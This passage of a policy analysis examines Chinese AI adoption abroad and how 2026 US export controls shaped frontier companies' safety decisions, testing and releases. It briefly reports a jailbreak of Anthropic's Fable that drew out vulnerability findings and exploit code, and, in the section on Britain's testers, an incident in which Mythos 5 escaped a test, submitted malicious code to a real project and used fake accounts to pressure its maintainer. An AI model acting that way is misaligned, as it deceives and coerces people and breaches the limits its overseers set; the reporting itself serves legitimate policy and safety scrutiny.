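The most commonly cited figures on buyers outside China come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. They suggest that American restrictions may have caused the rise by forcing China to build cheap, open models and give them away.

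In the week of 7–13 September 2026, OpenRouter handled 127 trillion tokens. Yicai Global attributed 61.2 trillion of them to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones, which gives Chinese models 48% of all traffic but 74% of the traffic attributed to the two countries. By the week of 5–11 October, the Chinese share of all traffic was about 50%, based on figures in a Chinese state newspaper article, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions in global* (Chu, 2026).

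Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, and Anthropic charges $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. A company that spent $100 on output from each would get 357 million tokens from DeepSeek and 4 million from Anthropic, so 99% of its tokens would be Chinese despite the equal spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending.

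OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated the company's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. A separate Fortune (2026) article reported that only 6.1% of American businesses that pay for AI through Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, paid for platforms that serve open models.

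### American buyers of Chinese models

American companies have also switched to Chinese models, which is hard to explain by restricted access. Chinese models supplied about 60% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Park, citing CNBC, gives a lower peak of 46% but reports that the share rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. Washington was not restricting these companies' access to American models that February.

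Price explains buyers' behaviour better than restriction does. Park reports that the leading Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. DigitalToday reports that after several American AI companies switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, large customers such as Walmart and Uber capped their use or moved staff to cheaper models.

The timing also counts against the June 2026 order as the main cause. Chu reported that in the week of 5 October, Chinese models led American ones on OpenRouter for the 24th week in a row. That streak therefore began in late April, more than six weeks before the order.

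American controls could still have sent buyers to Chinese AI indirectly, if they are the reason that Chinese models are cheap and open. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied code projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans, a difference of about one copy of each project every eight weeks.

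Jin and colleagues rightly present this as a correlation. China was already promoting open source before the chip controls. The most important controls also came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that release gave Chinese developers another strong reason to change what they were doing.

### Adoption by country

Wang and Siler-Evans compared visits from 135 countries to 20 American and Chinese AI services between April 2024 and August 2025. The Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 6%. American services still had about 93% of visits in August 2025. The count leaves out phone apps, models that people run on their own machines, and software that sends requests directly to a model, so it probably understates the use of open Chinese models.

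The Chinese share grew in every country, and it grew most in poorer countries or those close to China. In Yemen it went from 5% to 35%. But national income accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries. Wang and Siler-Evans also tested price, language and diplomacy, and concluded that none of them explained the pattern well. Most people use free versions, so they never see the difference in price. The researchers think Chinese models were not good enough before R1.

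Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* offers the best support for the claim that denying buyers American AI sends them to Chinese AI. DeepSeek was strongest in countries such as Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba (ClickOrlando, 2026). These markets are small, since Microsoft found that only 8% of working-age people in Belarus and 6% in Cuba used AI at all. Microsoft's AI products compete with DeepSeek.

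People in these countries had few American services to choose from, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a Brazilian bank would do if it had to wait six months for a licence. Microsoft also estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Most African countries are not under American sanctions, and Microsoft points to other reasons for the higher use: DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei promotes it.

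A single figure for a country's use of Chinese AI can mislead, as South Korea shows. Microsoft found very little use of DeepSeek there. But between January and August 2026, South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and 49.3% of them were based on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025. The Hugging Face figures come from a Korean think tank and are reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026). South Korea is an American ally with plenty of Nvidia chips, but its developers could not have built on ChatGPT's main models because OpenAI does not publish their weights.

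Openness alone doesn't explain the use of Chinese models, because American companies publish some open models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that among research papers using only one family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, while OpenAI's open models appeared in 0.7% of papers.

Chinese open models probably overtook American ones in downloads because they were better. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that the best Chinese open model surpassed the best American one in December 2024, and that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models about seven months later. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated systems fetch the same small models repeatedly. But Lambert and Brand also found that OpenAI's larger open model was downloaded far more than is usual for its size, which suggests that developers would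 use more American open models if there were more good ones.

Some of the quality of Chinese models may have come from American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build its K3 model from Anthropic's Fable. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If they are true, stopping Chinese developers from copying American models would make Chinese models less attractive to buyers, whereas restricting customers' access to American models can push them toward Chinese ones.

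### National models built on Qwen

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to governments. They count Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2 Think, both built on Alibaba's Qwen, among the alternatives that countries seek when American AI looks unreliable.

The dates don't fit that explanation well. Both models came out in 2025, months before Washington restricted any American model, and the Emirates was getting more American technology at the time. Singapore's programme had already built versions on open models from Meta and Google and could have kept using them. It needed a model it could adapt to South-East Asian languages, and Qwen was a strong starting point. A government can also switch to a different base model later. The second version of K2 Think, released in January 2026, uses one developed in Abu Dhabi.

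### The releases after the June order

On 13 June 2026, the day after the government's order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "none of this was coincidence."

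The order may well have affected the advertising, and perhaps the release dates. It cannot have caused anyone to build these models, because training a system as large as GLM-5.2 takes months. Sakana's offer also shows that a buyer who leaves an American supplier need not choose a Chinese one.

GLM-5.2 was at least a plausible substitute. Zhao reported in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大* that it scored 74.4 on a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a harder test it scored 13, half of Opus's score. James (2026) reported in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5* that it also ran on Huawei chips. A buyer would therefore not necessarily need Nvidia chips either.

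Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the shutdown as an opening for Z.ai, but that does not mean buyers switched. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects countries to seek assured access to foreign models while preparing domestic or modified open-source ones in case that access fails. A ministry that did this might download GLM-5.2 as a backup and keep paying Anthropic. The download would count towards the figures for Chinese models, but Anthropic would not lose the customer unless Washington cut the ministry off again.

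### Evidence that would separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more by comparing buyers who differ in only one respect.

| Possible cause | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Denial of chips | Orders for Huawei chips in Malaysia and Brazil after the November 2026 rule, and in similar countries that the rule does not list |
| Fear of losing a model | Customers who lost Fable in June and customers of American models that stayed online: who moved, where they went, and whether they came back |
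| Price | The same customers before and after DeepSeek raises its prices or an American company matches them |
| Openness | Closed and open models of similar price and quality |
| Local adaptation | Chinese and American open models trained further on the same local-language data |
| Quality | Adoption before and after a new model takes the lead at an unchanged price |

Much of this information exists, but companies hold it. Anthropic and its cloud partners know which customers came back after the June order, and OpenRouter can see what its users switched to.

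The November rule should be especially informative because Washington tightened access for Malaysia only four months after loosening it for the Emirates. If denial matters a great deal, Malaysian buyers should move towards Chinese chips and Emirati buyers away from them. But diversion risk put Malaysia on the list, so its data centres may already have had closer Chinese ties than their neighbours did. Researchers would need records from before November to tell whether the rule had changed anything.

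## What serving foreign policy has done to companies' safety decisions

Restricting American models may push buyers towards Chinese AI. David Sacks warned the administration about the restrictions in June 2026, when it had just shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay another. He wrote that the United States was departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The restrictions also took safety decisions away from the companies that built the models. In other cases a company changed its own rules, and it is much harder to tell whether foreign policy was the reason.

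### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

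At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

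Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

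Anthropic obeyed but objected in public. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Other models on sale could do the same. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with such a weakness, no frontier company could release anything new. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

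Anthropic's later tests supported its point about other models. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, the government had published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not check the government's side.

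Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts considered the original safeguards strong, though perhaps still inadequate for such a capable model.

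Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The Bureau often sends these letters about chip exports to China. Kessler said the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and that those departments did not review this one.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department first treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology in the June letter. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its own earlier advice on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

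### The settlement

The government lifted the ban in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and let the company's own foreign staff use it again. He did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). So for a few days the government allowed the more dangerous version while still blocking the safer one. A reasonable explanation is that officials could check a list of 100 institutions but not Fable's millions of users.

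Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

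Anthropic published its own list of promises:

- Government testers will get earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard.

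The government overruled Anthropic's decision to release the models and gained a say in later releases, but this may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. By Anthropic's account, the technique had only exposed routine defensive work. The ban also took Mythos away for two weeks from people who were using it to protect their networks.

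### The staged release of GPT-5.6

At the government's request, but without an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Officials were approving customers one at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

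CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the partners. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Although Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of new models, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because it had just seen the Commerce Department force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure.

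The delay may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, about a month of computing on 1,000 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Axios reported that CAISI had done additional testing, but not that it had found any new flaw.

### Safety or rationing

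One view is that the government used these restrictions to enforce safety on companies that wanted to sell. Another is that it was rationing a strategic technology and giving Americans priority.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, makes a good case against the safety explanation. The June order shut out French and British specialists defending critical infrastructure but did not apply to American cybercriminals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the first institutions to regain Mythos were all American. Semafor also reported that US officials were concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

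But the use of nationality is weaker evidence of rationing than it seems, because export law gives the Commerce Department no power over an American using a model at home. GPT-5.6 is a better test because officials could ask OpenAI for any limits they liked. They kept most Americans waiting along with everyone else, which fits a concern about safety.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to let Britain's government testers see new models before an American review. Safety is a poor explanation for the request, because delaying a safety test does not make a model safer. Most likely, fear of hackers led to the restrictions, and officials then wanted to keep the control they had gained.

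Some people saw the June order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme hawkishness. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that punishment was not the whole explanation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the department.

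Kahn also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon. Anthropic had called the first version of Mythos too dangerous for general release. If companies conclude that frank warnings invite bans, they may publish fewer of them, which would be a serious loss. So far, this is only a plausible risk.

### Rules on foreign access since June

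Since June the government has controlled foreign access to models mainly through letters and requests to individual companies. The November rule on remote access covers chips and servers, not models, so it did not extend the legal theory in Lutnick's letter to the whole industry.

Under the voluntary framework in the 2 June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

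Officials may have more control in practice than a voluntary framework implies. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the first partners to try their new models. Its two sources were unnamed, and a White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The same week, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix software vulnerabilities. One of the sources said the programme would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models.

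A foreign customer, such as a bank in Seoul, can work out from the November rule whether its data centre needs a licence for chips, but it cannot look up whether it will be allowed to use the next Mythos. Chatham House considers this unpredictability bad for security as well as for investors. It adds that restricting a model just before release does nothing to slow the development of more powerful models, which companies can still use internally.

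### Gulf shareholders

A government can also seek influence over a company by owning part of it. Gulf state funds bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic while their governments were negotiating for American chips.

| Company | Gulf investors | What is known about the size | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX of Abu Dhabi, since 2024 | The 2024 funding announcement gave no separate figure | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors |
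| xAI | MGX and the Qatari and Omani state funds in 2024; Saudi Arabia's Humain in 2026 | Humain invested $3 billion, a little over 1% of xAI's value at the time | Elon Musk, now through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | A Mubadala company from Abu Dhabi in 2024, Qatar's state fund in 2025, MGX in 2026 | About $500 million in 2024, for shares without votes; the later announcements gave no separate figures | A trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors |

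When the companies announced the funding, they did not say what voting rights came with most of these shares. None of the funds is known to have a seat on the board of the company it invested in.

Anthropic changed its position the most. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025, Wired published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

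Amodei argued that Anthropic needed Middle Eastern investment to stay at the frontier, and estimated that $100 billion or more was available there. He still opposed building the largest data centres in the Gulf, because whoever held them could gain power over AI. But other companies had accepted such projects, and he thought this left Anthropic at a disadvantage that it had to make up for elsewhere.

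American foreign policy indirectly affected Anthropic's decision. Two months earlier, Trump had unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus where OpenAI was to build. By approving such projects, Washington made it harder for a company to stay out of the Gulf. Amodei did not say that any official had pressed him to take Gulf money.

There is no public evidence that a Gulf shareholder has changed a company's choice of customers or its safety rules, but Amodei identified how it could happen. He wanted purely financial investment, but worried that the hope of more money in later rounds would give investors "soft power". A fund with 1% of the shares has little voting power, but executives who hope it will put $5 billion into the next round may hesitate to cut off a ministry of the government that owns it.

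### Which governments the companies serve

The companies' published rules mostly restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also refused to serve any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever the company was based. Amodei later said cutting off Chinese-linked firms had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. No government had ordered the ownership restriction, so it is good evidence that a company can share its government's aims without being told to. The restriction also disadvantaged Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

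Neither company publishes criteria for judging how a government treats its own people. A police force in Abu Dhabi is in a country they support, but a bookshop in Shanghai is not. xAI has fewer rules. Its 2025 acceptable use policy asked customers to obey the law and avoid harming people. That November, xAI agreed with Humain to make its Grok model available across Saudi Arabia.

All three may still turn down particular agencies in private. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company refused a government for safety reasons, lost the contract, or acted on a hint from the US government.

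### Uses the companies refuse abroad

Usage policies apply to foreign governments as they do to other customers, but companies can make exceptions. Anthropic's published terms let it adapt its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits national security and intelligence uses unless it has reviewed and approved them. Neither company publishes a list of the exceptions it has granted.

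The available evidence suggests that Anthropic gives Washington looser terms than its allies. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations, and Chatham House cites reports that the company's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is allowed to use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Foreign policy may not explain the difference, since ENISA's job is defensive and it may never have asked for more. Still, "Anthropic's usage policy" can refer to quite different rules for different governments.

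Microsoft has enforced its terms against a close American ally. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company does not normally look at what its customers store, so it enforced the rule only after journalists had found the evidence. The unit could still take its data to another provider.

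Competition between countries has also given companies a public reason to relax their limits. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google may have believed this, wanted military contracts, or both.

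### Europe's wait for Mythos

Foreign governments want access to new models partly to defend themselves and partly to learn what the models can do. In late May 2026, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides were still discussing how to keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, when the Commerce Department issued its order.

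The European Union lost an offer of access to Claude Mythos, though some accounts describe it as losing access it already had. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). In the meantime the Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

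Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The order directly caused less than three weeks of the delay. Talks about the terms took up much of the rest, and the government's continuing control over Mythos partners may have slowed those talks.

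European law may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. In August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act, and ENISA received the model within weeks. Months earlier, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said that the Commission would use those powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had already offered access, so the threat may have made little difference, but it shows that governments other than Washington can also press a company to disclose more.

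### Britain's testers

The clearest case of foreign policy limiting a safety test involves Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that checks new models for dangerous abilities. It had been testing Anthropic's models, including Fable, before their release.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm. The episode also revealed a weakness in the institute's test, which had let the model reach the outside world.

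Anthropic then left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company gave no reason and did not connect the decision with the July findings. Later that month it withheld a second model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

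By then the White House had said it wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tests "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since dropped its request. Developers do not have to share models with the institute before release, but *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they can now do so without running afoul of the administration.

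The request is well documented, and it concerned the institute, whose work had just exposed a serious failure. The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld the second model. It is less certain that it explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, because the company might have been worried about the security of the institute's tests after July. Nobody can know what the institute would have found in either model. But a second group of testers often notices what the first has missed, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

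### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff of METR, a private American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

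OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company let in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to study an agreed subject. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements let outsiders learn more about how the companies make safety decisions, and neither company attributed them to foreign policy. The arrangements cannot fully replace testing by foreign governments. Unlike a bank regulator, METR cannot order a company to change and can only publish what it finds. METR also has no duty to warn the British government about a danger to British hospitals, and an evaluator without a security clearance cannot compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about hackers.

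Anthropic's promises to Washington create a further risk, because American officials now see its reports on misuse before the public does. If Anthropic caught a friendly Gulf government using Claude to hack dissidents' phones, the State Department might ask the company to keep the report quiet, and Anthropic would know that the Commerce Department could restore its controls. No such request is on record. Early access also has a legitimate purpose, since it gives officials time to warn the victims.

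### Where government involvement raised standards

The June order pushed companies to work on a common way of judging how serious a jailbreak is, which they had neglected. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on four criteria. The scores below are estimates for the Amazon technique, based on Anthropic's account of it.

| Criterion | What it measures | Likely score for the Amazon technique |
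|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools | Low, because weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Low, because it unlocked one narrow behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the result into an attack | Uncertain: the request was simple, but most of the results were only descriptions of flaws |
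| Discoverability | How easily other people could find the technique | High, because asking a model to fix flaws in code is an obvious thing to try |

If such a scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have argued about a score instead of whether a whole model should be on the market. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in keeping scores low, so CAISI or another outside body would need to check the scores.

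Anthropic also promised to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and to offer a programme through which researchers can submit new jailbreaks. It might have done some of this anyway, since it was working with CAISI before the order. But it made the promises while settling with the government, and some go beyond its earlier practice, which makes them the best evidence that state pressure has improved safety.

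The improvement depends on which companies officials choose to approach. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected more rules on model releases. Until those rules exist, a developer that has made no commitments can release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards than Fable's, unless the Commerce Department learns of the plan in time to send another letter.
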